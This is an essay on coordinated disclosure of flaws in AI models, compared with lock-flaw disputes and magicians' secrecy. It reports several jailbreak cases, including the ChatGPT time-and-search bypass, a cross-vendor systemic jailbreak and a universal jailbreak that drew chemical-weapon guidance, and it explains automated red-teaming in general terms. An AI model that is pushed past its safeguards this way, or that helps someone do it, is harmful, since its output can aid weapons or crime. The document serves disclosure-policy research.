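# Whether responsible disclosure of AI model flaws survives when anyone can find them

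## What disclosure norms are and what counts as a flaw in an AI model

Disclosure norms are customs about whom to tell, how much to say, and when, after finding a weakness in somebody else's product. In computer security the usual custom is coordinated disclosure, long called responsible disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. This custom took shape when few people could find flaws, so a finder who kept quiet for some weeks could expect the flaw to stay secret. Cheap automated search now lets almost anyone find flaws, which raises the question of whether private reporting still protects people, particularly when the product is an AI model.

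Even the choice of whom to tell can be hard. In November 2024 David Kuszmar, a freelance security researcher, accidentally found a way to make OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, give instructions for illegal activities that it normally refuses. According to heise online's news report *ChatGPT*, he contacted OpenAI, which referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform that takes in flaw reports for companies. The FBI and other US authorities showed no interest. He then approached OpenAI again together with the news site BleepingComputer, whose editors had reproduced the technique, but again without success. Only the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes flaw reports between finders and makers, succeeded in reaching OpenAI. CERT/CC's official record, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), shows that OpenAI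 was notified on December 16, 2024 and that the record was published 45 days later, on January 30, 2025. It credits Kuszmar and states that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. BleepingComputer found that the technique still worked with a few small changes.

### Silence, coordination and full disclosure

Kuszmar had two simpler options. He could have said nothing, or posted everything on the day he found it.

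CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* gives the reasoning behind each. Finders who stay silent hope that malicious people will not find the flaw themselves. Makers sometimes prefer silence too, to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and may enforce it with a non-disclosure agreement. There is little data on how well silence works, because the flaws are hidden. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw and all its details at once, typically with a reproducer, which is code or instructions that trigger the flaw. Some finders who do this never warn the maker. They argue that customers deserve to know what they have bought, that informed customers can defend themselves and demand a fix, and that other researchers need the details to check the claim.

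Coordinated disclosure sits between these. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines it as a process in which the public learns of a vulnerability only after the maker has received a report and had sufficient time to address it. How long the public waits therefore depends on what counts as "sufficient". Disclosure can also be partial. A maker may warn only its own customers, which is impractical for widely used software, or a finder may publish enough for users to take precautions but withhold the technical details that would help an attacker.

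### A coordinated disclosure, step by step

In July 2026, five cybersecurity bodies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published guidance for software makers titled *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). It gives a fair picture of how the disclosure process should go.

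The finder reports the flaw through the channel named in the maker's published policy, with a summary and, ideally, a minimal example that reproduces it. The maker confirms receipt within a set time, such as two to three business days, then checks whether the flaw puts users at risk and how urgent it is.

The flaw then stays secret for an agreed period, called the embargo. The maker's policy may set its length, or the maker and finder may negotiate it. In computer security, many finders announce their own deadline, traditionally 90 days. CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may discover the flaw independently and each additional participant makes a leak more likely. During the embargo, the maker develops a fix, shares it with the finder for checking, and looks for other flaws of the same type.

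Then the maker publishes an advisory, which anyone should be able to read without paying or logging in. It carries a CVE identifier, the standard label for a publicly known vulnerability. The guidance discourages silent fixes, since far fewer users install an update when nobody has told them that it fixes a vulnerability. Under the guidance, makers should also consider crediting the finder in the advisory. Some makers also pay finders through a bug bounty programme. The policy should also offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who do this research in good faith.

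CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* adds deployment as a separate phase after publication, because a fix protects nobody until somebody installs it. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own servers mostly avoids this problem, since every user gets the fix when the maker updates the service. The problem is acute for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the maker cannot update copies already on other people's machines.

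### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A large language model learns from text, and some of what it learns would help a person make a weapon or break into a network. Safeguards are measures that stop it from giving such help. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes several layers of safeguards: training the model to behave safely, using safety classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers), controlling who gets access, and later monitoring use.

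A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. Any harm normally comes from what the model then writes or does, not from a breach of the maker's servers or other customers' accounts. Some jailbreaks work for only one topic, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, though studies differ on how wide the range must be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, two researchers who test models for such weaknesses, regard universal jailbreaks as the main concern and report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that even the most advanced models are vulnerable to them.

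### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. This definition suits software, where the policy is usually something like "strangers cannot read this file", but it suits AI models less well because many of their failures involve no attacker.

In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common reporting form, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore start from the broader term "flaw". They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. They give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same core definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that safety engineers tend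 to say "hazard" and security professionals "vulnerability". To separate these cases, their form includes questions about whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. From here on, "vulnerability" means a flaw that someone with bad intent could use.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from real court cases in which lawyers filed briefs citing precedents that a language model had made up. The model's tendency to invent cases is a flaw, and a hazard for anyone who relies on it. Filing the briefs was an incident. Nobody attacked anything, so "vulnerability" is the wrong word. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for malware is a vulnerability, even if nobody has misused it yet.

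### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Security researchers disagree about whether AI models need separate disclosure rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe two positions in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. Some researchers consider AI flaws special because they exploit rules that a model inferred from data rather than rules that a programmer wrote. Others argue that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether the target is a database or a chatbot. The second view seems right about leaks but is much less helpful for jailbreaks, which differ from ordinary bugs in three ways that affect how people report and fix them.

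The most basic difference between a language model's flaws and ordinary software bugs is that results vary between tries. An ordinary bug usually fails the same way each time on the same version of a program, though some bugs depend on timing, and a working reproducer is enough to show that the bug exists. A language model's answers involve chance, so the same prompt can be refused once and succeed the next time. McGregor and colleagues encountered this problem at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 participants searched for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. Many reports consisted of one prompt and one bad answer, but the judges already knew that the model sometimes failed and wanted evidence that it failed systematically. They first added $50 rewards for interesting single cases, alongside $500 for systematic ones, but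 had to withdraw the $50 reward for jailbreaks by the end of the first day because participants could mass-produce them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* recommends that reports about a model's outputs give the frequency of bad answers across relevant prompts. Fixes are also a matter of degree, because a model's maker can make a technique fail far more often without ever showing that it has stopped working.

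One technique may also work on many makers' models. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a jailbreak, again reported by Kuszmar, that worked with almost the same wording on services from eight makers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. A second jailbreak affected seven. A flaw in a shared software library can likewise affect many products, but one repair to the library can serve all of them. Rival AI makers train and guard their models separately, so each needs its own fix, and whoever publishes first exposes the others. In this case, the makers also got unequal notice. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Google and several others on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X, for its Grok chatbot, only on April 8. It published on April 25, which gave OpenAI 50 days' notice and X 17.

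The Chinese company DeepSeek is the only maker with a formal statement in the same record. It called the matter a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC's entry for DeepSeek reads "Not Affected", although the note itself names the company among the affected services. DeepSeek and CERT/CC were apparently describing the same behaviour but disagreed over whether it counted as a vulnerability.

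The remaining difference is that somebody has to decide what "harmful" means. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk "dual use" (work that serves both attackers and defenders), low-risk dual use, and benign uses such as debugging. When requests involve searching for software vulnerabilities, the company aims to block what other widely available models cannot do and sees value in allowing the rest, so the line moves whenever a competitor's model improves. Anthropic also blocks some requests it considers mostly harmless, as a safety margin, and made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A prompt that gets past the classifier may therefore obtain something Anthropic would have been willing to provide.

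The DEF CON judges had the same trouble on a smaller scale. Whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on what the user wanted it for, and some material was illegal or taboo in one culture and acceptable in another. Makers' policies reflect this uncertainty. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that flaws breaching conventional security goals were in scope 91% of the time, but jailbreaks only 27%. Someone who finds a jailbreak may therefore learn that the maker's reporting programme doesn't cover it.

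### Automated search and the number of finders

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary. In automated red-teaming, software searches for flaws, often using another AI model as the adversary. It tries many requests, scores the answers, and focuses on the most promising approaches. Developers can use these tools to find weaknesses before release, and outsiders can use them too, with good or bad intentions.

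Kuszmar found his jailbreak through curiosity and luck. Someone with an automated tool needs access to the model and some money, but much less skill or patience. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, now ranks the safeguards of four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, already public techniques.

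That abundance complicates the idea of rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw. If a model has hundreds of ways to get past its safeguards, two people may well find different ones. Each flaw is then more likely to stay secret than it seems, but keeping it secret does less to protect the model, because an attacker who never learns of it can find another with the same effect.

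### Four conditions for private reporting

A finder who reports a flaw privately withholds a warning from the people at risk, hoping that the delay will protect them. That is reasonable only if four conditions hold, at least roughly. The conditions are this report's inference from the purpose of each step, and none of the guides above lists them in this form. The evidence from locks, software and AI models matters to the extent that it shows whether these conditions hold.

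1. The finder is probably alone. An embargo keeps a flaw only from people who do not already have it or something equally useful. CERT/CC is blunt on this point: "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." What counts is how soon. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of somebody else finding a flaw is 5% in any month, independently of the months before. A three-month embargo then has about an 86% chance of ending with the secret intact. At 50% a month the chance is about 12%.

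2. Somebody will receive the report and act on it. Kuszmar went through a company, a platform, several public authorities and a news site before anyone did. Barton-Cooper sent xAI, the maker of Grok, a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at all at 36% of the companies they studied.

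3. The fix arrives before attackers do. This depends on the first condition, since a quick fix can outrun even frequent rediscovery, and also on whether a real fix exists. If small changes to a jailbreak revive it, the embargo may end with users little safer than when it began.

4. Finders have reason to comply. Nobody can force a stranger to keep a secret, so the process relies on credit, payment, legal safety and a belief that reporting does some good. Small inducements can matter a good deal. At DEF CON one security engineer, at first annoyed when the judges turned down single-prompt jailbreaks, went on to document systematic failures and earned $2,350; McGregor and colleagues believe that without the early $50 payments the engineer would have given up. Where the channels are confusing, Longpre and colleagues observe, many people simply post their jailbreaks on social media.

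## The case for keeping flaws within the trade, and its record in locksmithing

Coordinated disclosure ends with publication, but many locksmiths thought the public should never hear of a lock's flaws. They traditionally regarded the inner workings of locks as what the computer scientist Matt Blaze called "restricted knowledge". Blaze's research set off a bitter quarrel with the trade in 2003. The case for the locksmiths' position is stronger than its critics usually admit, and it has been tried with locks for far longer than with computers.

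### Why locksmiths wanted secrecy

Perhaps the clearest case for keeping lock flaws within the trade comes from the FAQ of a locksmiths' online discussion group, quoted in a thread called *'Safe cracking' article and matt Blaze*. According to the FAQ, installing a software patch takes a bit of effort, but the owner of a flawed lock has to buy a new one and have it fitted, and the manufacturer is "pretty certain not to make it available for free". Hundreds of thousands of people may own the lock without ever learning of the flaw. The lock still protects them because the people who attack doors are mostly "the unmotivated and ignorant", while skilled attackers prefer computers, which they can reach from a distance.

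Publication threatens this arrangement by teaching flaws to people who didn't know about them. A former maintenance man in the same thread claimed only a small security benefit from secrecy, but he feared a physical version of "script kiddies", people who carry out attacks that others devised. The Associated Locksmiths of America (ALOA), the main US trade association, made the same prediction in 2006 about a technique then in the news, saying that "the most probable effect will be to stimulate the interest of would-be burglars".

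Some people outside the trade agreed with much of this. Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, told fellow cryptographers that the lock is very rarely the easiest way in. He had once tested the security of a Silicon Valley company's building and got past a hand scanner and fairly secure locks with three everyday objects. He added that better locks existed but most users would not pay for them, so telling people about weak ones would change little.

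Publishing a flaw helps the owners who hear of it and replace their locks, and hurts the rest if burglars learn something new. Secrecy is the better policy if few owners would act and few burglars already know. Either condition could easily hold for a cheap front-door lock. But this argument for secrecy covers only locks already on doors. Someone buying a new lock has to pay for one anyway, and could choose a better one if the locksmith mentioned the flaw. Makers also sometimes pay for replacements. One participant in the thread pointed to Kryptonite, a bicycle-lock company then running a recall, and argued that earlier disclosure would probably have cost it less.

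### Hobbs and the lock controversy of 1851

The American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London in 1851 for the Great Exhibition, a world's fair where his employers, Day & Newell of New York, were showing a bank lock called the Parautoptic. According to *National Insecurity* (Kastner, 2006), Hobbs planned to promote the lock by opening rival British locks in public.

Much of the detail comes from Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, published in 1853. Charles Tomlinson edited the book, George Dodd compiled it, and Hobbs supplied material and corrected every sheet before printing. The record is full and reprints the makers' letters at length, but Hobbs was one of the contestants.

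Two British firms had the highest reputations. Chubb made a "Detector" lock that was supposed to show if someone had tampered with it, and advertised it as offering "perfect security". Bramah had displayed a padlock in its Piccadilly shop window for decades and offered 200 guineas (£210) to anyone who could make an instrument to open it.

Hobbs first opened a Chubb lock in a few minutes in front of some scientific men at the exhibition. People who had not been there questioned whether the test was fair, so on July 21 he wrote to Chubb that he would try again the next day on a lock fitted to a strong-room door in Westminster. The firm sent nobody. Eleven witnesses signed a letter stating that he opened the lock within 25 minutes, then locked it again in seven, without damaging it.

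The Bramah padlock took much longer, and accounts of how long differ because they count different things. Three arbitrators gave Hobbs 30 days alone with the lock, which they had sealed so that he could reach only the keyhole and hasp. He started on July 24 and showed them the open lock a month later, on August 23. An argument over whether Bramah could inspect the lock interrupted the work until August 16, and the arbitrators counted 16 days of work, during which he spent 51 hours in the room, a little over three hours a day. None of these figures includes the time he had already spent making tools.

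Bramah's firm paid Hobbs but protested the result. It objected that nobody had watched him work, and that the arbitrators had not tried the key until he had finished, which gave him time to repair any damage. It also objected that he had fixed apparatus to the surrounding woodwork, which a burglar could not have done to an iron door without being discovered. The firm later added that the padlock was about forty years old and inferior in three respects to the ones it then sold. The exhibition's jury doubted that opening a lock under unusual conditions proved it insecure.

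It is reasonable to object that the Bramah test allowed a man weeks of undisturbed access to the lock. His success proves that the lock could be opened, but it is much weaker evidence that a thief could have done it. The same objection does not apply to Chubb's lock, which was guarding a real strong room and was opened in 25 minutes.

Hobbs had not found anything very new, either. *Fraser's Magazine* pointed out in 1852 that the *Encyclopædia Britannica* had explained the approach nearly twenty years earlier. The encyclopaedia's writer, a Mr Ainger, also described how somebody had once advertised in the newspapers that he could open Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys. Demand for the locks suffered, and within days or weeks a Bramah employee named Russell had devised an improvement that cost nothing. (Kastner, who dates this to 1817, has Russell opening the locks; in the account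 that Hobbs and Dodd reprint, he devised the remedy.) The advertisement hurt sales and got a quick response, whereas the encyclopaedia entry attracted very little attention until Hobbs arrived.

Lockmakers responded quickly after 1851. Chubb brought out three improved locks and bought the rights to another inventor's patent. Bramah corrected the defects it had found and put a new padlock in its window with a new offer of 200 guineas. It removed the padlock after four months. Hobbs and Dodd attributed this to a serious applicant, while the firm blamed pestering by "men and boys". Other inventors also produced new locks, with mixed results. The Society of Arts gave a medal to a lock by a Mr Saxby, which Hobbs then opened in three minutes.

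It is hard to judge how much better the new locks were. Hobbs and Dodd doubted that Chubb's were an advance, but by then Hobbs was selling his own locks in London. The commercial damage is easier to judge, because both firms went on to prosper despite bankers' panicked letters to the newspapers. In 1954 the Chubb group bought the company that Hobbs had founded.

### The 1853 argument for publicity

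The opening chapter of the treatise defends discussing lock flaws in public. "Many well-meaning persons", it acknowledges, think that such discussion shows others how to be dishonest, but it replies that thieves "know already much more than we can teach them". It argues that honest people need the knowledge to have a fair chance, since dishonest people will be the first to use it. It adds that open discussion also stimulates invention, so the good will outweigh any harm.

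The authors support this by comparing it to food adulteration. When the public learned how traders adulterated London's milk, timid people complained that the exposure would teach others how to do it. The authors called this "a vain fear" because milkmen already knew how. They thought the exposure only taught buyers to look more carefully, and that the same held for bread, sugar, tea and wine.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The milkman knows the trick because he is the one cheating, but a burglar does not make locks and may not know how they fail. The milk buyer can also protect himself with "a little scrutiny and caution", whereas the lock owner has to buy another lock. The comparison fits a locksmith who knowingly sells a poor lock much better than it fits a thief, but the authors did not make that accusation. They thought lock-making could hardly involve intentional dishonesty.

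The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that criminals already knew, which the chapter asserts without examples. In a lecture in January 1851, quoted later in the book, a Mr Chubb described how gangs planned large burglaries. They watched the house, bribed servants to get at the keys, and quietly gave up if the locks seemed too strong. Such men had less need of Hobbs's skill. This supports the case for publicity a little, since he was not teaching them much that they wanted, but it also supports the locksmiths, who had always said that thieves usually find another way in.

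The 1853 book made an exception to its own principle of openness for a detail thought to be useful to thieves. It describes a new lock by E. B. Denison, who had not patented it because he thought patents obstructed science. A footnote mentions a further safeguard against a thief with occasional access to the open lock. Denison would explain the safeguard privately to manufacturers, because the thief's method was one that "for obvious reasons, it is not advisable to publish".

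### Matt Blaze's master keys

In a master-keyed building, each lock opens with its own key and with a master key that fits many or all of the other locks. Blaze, then at AT&T Labs, found that a person with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make the master key for the whole system. He warned in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) that this took little skill and left no evidence. Offices, schools, dormitories and apartment buildings were at risk.

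Blaze completed the research in the autumn of 2002 and privately sent details to the lock trade, the police and security specialists. He published his findings in January 2003, after seeing some evidence that the details were circulating in the "underground world". Resistant lock designs existed but were not widely sold, and the safest course in most cases was to give up master keys altogether.

The *New York Times* covered Blaze's paper, and locksmiths filled his inbox. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) writes that most called him a moron because everyone already knew about the method, and also irresponsible because it was much too dangerous to publish. A few added that it could not work. The first two complaints are compatible if "everyone" means everyone in the trade, and that troubled him. People told him that the industry had known for over half a century and had not warned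 its customers.

The exact age of the secret is uncertain. Fisher (2003), in *To Tell or Not to Tell*, quotes an earlier wording of the same essay in which Blaze wrote "over a century". It is also unclear how well the trade had documented the method. Sassaman was fairly certain that locksmithing journals had printed it, while Blaze had not found it in the literature and thought it was passed on as folklore.

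Knowledge of the method had certainly spread beyond locksmiths, and students and burglars had arrived at much the same method as Blaze. Several of his colleagues said the paper reminded them of their college days, and people found instructions posted online as much as 15 years earlier. *Locks and Full Disclosure* (Schneier, 2003) cites a thief who in 1994 made his own master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes and stole jewels worth $1.5 million. Apart from the customers, almost every interested party seems to have known.

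Some of the criticism came from outside the trade. Cohen (2003), in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, asked why Blaze had not consulted any locksmiths before calling the attack new, and whether he had data on what better locks cost or how burglars get in. The first question is somewhat unfair, since Blaze says his paper acknowledged that others must have found the method before him. The question about data is a good one, and neither side had an answer to it.

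By Blaze's summary two decades later, the trade argued that a fix would be a huge pain and expense, so everyone was better off keeping quiet. "I see their point, even if I personally reject it", he wrote. The expense is a good reason for a delay but a much weaker one for fifty years of silence, because in that time buildings go up, locks wear out and owners buy new systems anyway. Each purchase was a chance to choose a resistant design, but customers who did not know about the risk had no reason to pay extra for one.

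The quarrel also became personal. Blaze received death threats, and people published his home details so that others could see what lock he had. A trade magazine, *The National Locksmith*, ran monthly guest editorials denouncing him. One of its writers, Billy Edwards, who had written a book on master keying, refused to shake Blaze's hand when they met at a trade show a couple of years later. Blaze still thinks Edwards was acting out of genuine concern.

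Blaze's next paper, a survey called "Safecracking for the computer scientist", drew a similar reaction. *The second sincerest form of flattery* (Blaze, 2005) reports that about 50,000 people downloaded the draft in one weekend after a popular technology site linked to it. Locksmiths then wrote to his department chair, dean, provost and head of campus security at the University of Pennsylvania. Boing Boing's *Locksmiths freak out over "Safecracking for the computer scientist"* quotes an online post that accused him of publishing trade secrets in the name of research and urged colleagues to "nip it in the bud".

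This time there was hardly a flaw to hide, since the paper concluded that safes largely do what their makers promise and that computer security would do well to copy them. Some letters complained that he was distributing copyrighted photographs, but he had taken them himself and owned the copyright. The reaction makes it hard to believe that the trade was only weighing harm to customers. At least some of its members objected to outsiders discussing the subject at all.

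### Bump keys

A bump key is a specially modified key that can open many ordinary door locks. Bumping was the fairest test of the locksmith trade's prediction that publicizing flaws would teach burglars, because the technique was shown on television and then spread on the web.

Lock bumping was decades old before it became widely known. Security Laboratories, a site carrying the work of the lawyer and lock expert Marc Weber Tobias, traces it to an English patent of about 1925 and to a series of burglaries in Denmark in the 1980s. Patents are public, so anyone could have looked up the trade's secret. Snopes' *Bump Keys* (2007) attributes the technique's sudden fame to a Dutch television programme of April 2005 and similar videos, which spread online the following year. In March 2006 a Dutch consumer organisation published tests carried out with the police and TOOOL, a club of hobby lockpickers,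 and reported that most of the locks opened easily.

Tobias had meanwhile been talking to the US Postal Inspection Service about the locks on post office boxes. He began in December 2005 and published a warning in early April. Much like a software researcher, he kept quiet for a limited time, in his case four months. According to his account in Engadget's *The Lockdown* (2006), the service never asked him to hold back, and some of its managers wanted him to publish so that Washington would pay attention.

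ALOA responded on August 28, 2006, after a summer of demonstrations in which an eleven-year-old girl with no experience opened a popular lock in seconds. Security Laboratories' *ALOA Response* (2020) reproduces both the association's press release and Tobias's answer. ALOA blamed "attention-seeking individuals" for a panic. It said that locksmiths had used the method for 75 years and most burglars had not, but that burglars might start now that it was famous. This argument is more coherent than the letters Blaze received, because a technique that is harmless while obscure can become dangerous once it is widely known.

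Tobias replied that criminals had known for some time, and that locksmiths who also knew had kept selling the locks. He accused ALOA of preventing its members from telling the public about defects in any detail. After two years of publicity, he also challenged the association to find one article or press release stating that criminals had used the technique. If burglars were not bumping locks, publication had done little harm, but the danger Tobias was warning about had not appeared either.

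The hobbyists took his side. TOOOL's *Marc Tobias speaks … Amen!* answered reassurances from the manufacturer Mul-T-Lock by pointing out that two of its three locks had failed the Dutch test. Another manufacturer, Schlage, called bumping an industry-wide issue unrelated to the quality of its locks, asked for limits on who could get bump keys, and recommended its own resistant range in the same statement. Customers who wanted protection had to pay for it. Consumer Reports' *Unlocking the truth behind bump keys* (2008) put high-security locks at around $150, compared with $10 to $20 for inexpensive ones. By February 2008, Kwikset and other makers were marketing new products as bump-proof, so publicity had at least created a market for them.

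### Whether burglars learned from it

Burglary statistics cannot show who was right about bump keys. The FBI counts both bumping a lock and kicking in a door as forcible entry, which accounted for about two-thirds of US burglaries in 2006. Burglary totals also change for many reasons unrelated to locks, so neither a rise nor a fall after 2006 would show whether the videos did harm.

Individual reports help only a little. In 2007 Snopes questioned whether criminals were widely using bump keys, and a year later Consumer Reports advised that bumping should not be a homeowner's first worry. But a thief who opens a lock cleanly may leave nothing for the police to record, and the victim may assume that somebody forgot to lock up. Any harm that came from secrecy would be missing from the records for the same reason. When Blaze wrote that keeping quiet had "kind of worked" for a hundred years, a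 woman who had lived alone answered that she doubted it. She suspected that men with a locksmith friend or some skill of their own had been terrorising former partners, and that nobody had heard about it. She gave no examples, though statistics would not have captured such cases.

On this evidence, the wave of burglaries that ALOA feared either did not come or was too small to notice. The locksmiths' own reason for thinking publication useless helps explain why. If the lock is rarely the easiest way in, a thief gains little from learning to open it, and Consumer Reports names kicking the door as the most common type of forced entry. This is limited comfort for AI models, because it depends on there being an easier alternative, and there is none when a jailbreak gives help that nobody could readily get elsewhere.

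### Rules about use

By the mid-2000s, locksmiths were no longer the only people who knew how locks fail, and no association could change that. People with this knowledge still showed some restraint. The discussion group's FAQ describes a compromise in which experienced members will talk about how locks work, but few will tell a stranger how to open a particular lock or safe without some sign that the request is legitimate. Hobby lockpickers have two customary rules that restrict what they do with the knowledge but leave them free to share it. They should open only locks that they own or have permission to open, and they should leave alone any lock that somebody relies on.

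It is difficult to know how well such rules work. One lockpicking teacher told Blaze that, as far as the teacher knew, no pupil had yet used the skill for evil, which is encouraging but a small sample. Nobody can enforce the rules on someone who learns alone from a video.

People on opposite sides of the publication dispute could still agree on restricting tools. Locksmith Ledger's *Key Bumping Solutions*, written for the trade, called for the authorities to treat bump keys as burglary tools. Tobias did too, and he also proposed banning the sale of ready-cut bump keys across state lines. Both positions resemble publishing a software flaw while withholding the code that reproduces it, because a ready-made tool saves an unskilled attacker the work.

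Private contact with lock makers also survived where the makers wanted it. Tobias wrote a book about weaknesses in the high-security locks made by the American company Medeco. The Locksmith Journal's *McNallyOfficial Sued by Proven Industries For Lock Bypass Video!* reports that Medeco acknowledged the flaws and worked with him on its next version. The article presents this as the example that another lock company should have followed.

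That company was Proven Industries of Florida, which sells a $130 lock for trailer hitches. In March 2025 it answered its critics with a promotional clip of a man attacking the lock with a sledgehammer. A month later Trevor McNally, a former US marine with millions of followers for his lock-opening videos, replied with a video in which he showed a few seconds of the clip while sipping from a juice box, then opened the lock in seconds with an improvised tool. None of the accounts mentions a private warning to the company, and McNally posted more videos as it kept complaining.

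Proven sued McNally in May. Wilkins's *Lock Company Sues Man Who Picked Its Lock, Gets Horribly Humiliated* reports that the eight claims included copyright infringement and "defamation by implication", the latter because McNally had not spoken a word. The company's lawyers had also sent takedown demands under US copyright law. Blaze had warned in 2005, after the complaints about his photographs, that such demands could become an effective way to suppress unwelcome research.

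In *Proven Industries Inc v. McNally* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida denied the company's emergency request for an injunction on June 25, for reasons the judge had given aloud at a hearing. According to the Locksmith Journal, the judge found that McNally's use of the clip was transformative and therefore fair. Wilkins quotes her as saying of critics in a capitalist market, "As long as it's not false, they say what they say". Proven dropped the case in July, before a final judgment. The dispute was about copyright and reputation, not about whether a finder should warn the maker first.

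The publicity hurt the company. The Locksmith Journal's *McNally vs Proven Industries Court Drama Gets Crazier* reports its claims of returned products, lost sales, and death threats and racial abuse from McNally's followers. The journal condemned the harassment but otherwise sided with McNally, unlike the editorials of 2003, although its writer runs a bump-key website and does not represent every locksmith. Proven also knew that the video was accurate. According to Vice's *This Lock Company Tried Suing a Guy for Picking Its Lock*, its lawyer admitted in court that an employee had repeated the trick. The defence asked whether anyone had thought to fix the lock instead of suing.

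## How secrecy fared in stage magic, chip cards and pathogen research

Locksmiths who were angry with Blaze complained to his university because they had no power over him. Others with secrets to protect have had more leverage. Magicians' societies can expel a member who reveals secrets, chip and car makers have gone to court, and governments that fund research on dangerous viruses can attach conditions to the money. How well each kind of pressure worked depended heavily on who else could have learned the secret.

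### The magicians' code

Magicians rely on custom to protect their secrets because the law does little to help. *The Effects of Exposure on the Ecology of the Magic Industry* (Sherlock, 2015) describes the case of Horace Goldin, who had patented a way of sawing a lady in half. In 1933 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds explained the trick in cigarette advertisements that ran in more than 1,200 American newspapers. Goldin sued and lost, because anyone could already learn the method by ordering a copy of his patent. Copyright does not cover a trick's method, though it can protect the performance, as a court confirmed in 2014 when Teller, of the duo Penn & Teller, sued a Dutch magician over a copied act. Trade secret law does not stop someone who works a trick out honestly, and a magician who shares the secret with colleagues may lose its protection.

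Jacob Loshin's *Secrets Revealed* (2007), a legal study of the trade, argues that magicians protect their secrets through their own norms rather than the law. Under these norms, the first person to publish a trick or perform it prominently gets the credit. Nobody else may use a method that its inventor has not shared or sold, but anyone may use it once it is widely available. A magician who rediscovers a long-unused trick counts as its inventor. Above all, magicians should not expose secrets to the public.

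The more valuable a magic trick is, the harder it is for an outsider to learn. Anyone can buy what Loshin calls "popular magic" in a shop. "Common magic" circulates in clubs, trade books and conventions, while inventors share "proprietary magic" with a few people they trust. Salmon (2007), in *Intellectual Property Among Magicians*, quotes a passage in which Loshin treats popular magic as misdirection, since it satisfies curious people and keeps them away from the more valuable secrets. This idea is hard to test because any secret that gets out can be classed as popular magic afterwards. For example, The Laboratorium's *IP Policy Is Tricky* (2007) points out that Penn & Teller performed the classic cups-and-balls trick with transparent cups and stayed in good standing. One could explain this by saying that the trick was only popular magic.

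The penalties are mostly social. When an English company sold copies of an illusion by the American magician Walter Blaney, Blaney told his friends in the Magic Circle, a London society of magicians. The company later went bankrupt, though Sherlock allows that this may have been a coincidence. In a better-documented case, a dealer was selling copies of a comedian's routine until Jay Marshall, a revered older magician, phoned to say he could not stay friends with both him and the comedian. The dealer sold his last two copies and then stopped.

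Both of those disputes were about copying within the trade. The code is also strict about telling outsiders, but magicians often object because the secret belongs to someone else. *Toward a Theory of Exposure* (Rappert and Kuhn, 2024) examines magicians' attitudes to revealing methods. Rappert and Kuhn asked hundreds of magicians, and fewer than 3% thought it acceptable to expose a living magician's trick, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Exposing one's own trick, or a dead magician's, was much easier to justify. Whether the audience paid also mattered. The Magic Circle's exposure committee investigated Kuhn after he contributed to a free London exhibition in 2019 that explained general principles such as misdirection. He thinks an entry fee would probably have prevented the controversy.

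### The Masked Magician and his successors

In November 1997 Fox broadcast the first of several specials in which a masked performer showed how stage illusions work. It drew 24.2 million viewers, more than any earlier Fox special. The performer was Val Valentino, a working magician. The mask may have been showmanship, but it also hid his identity from his colleagues for a while. Hollywood's Magic Castle, a private club for magicians, banned him.

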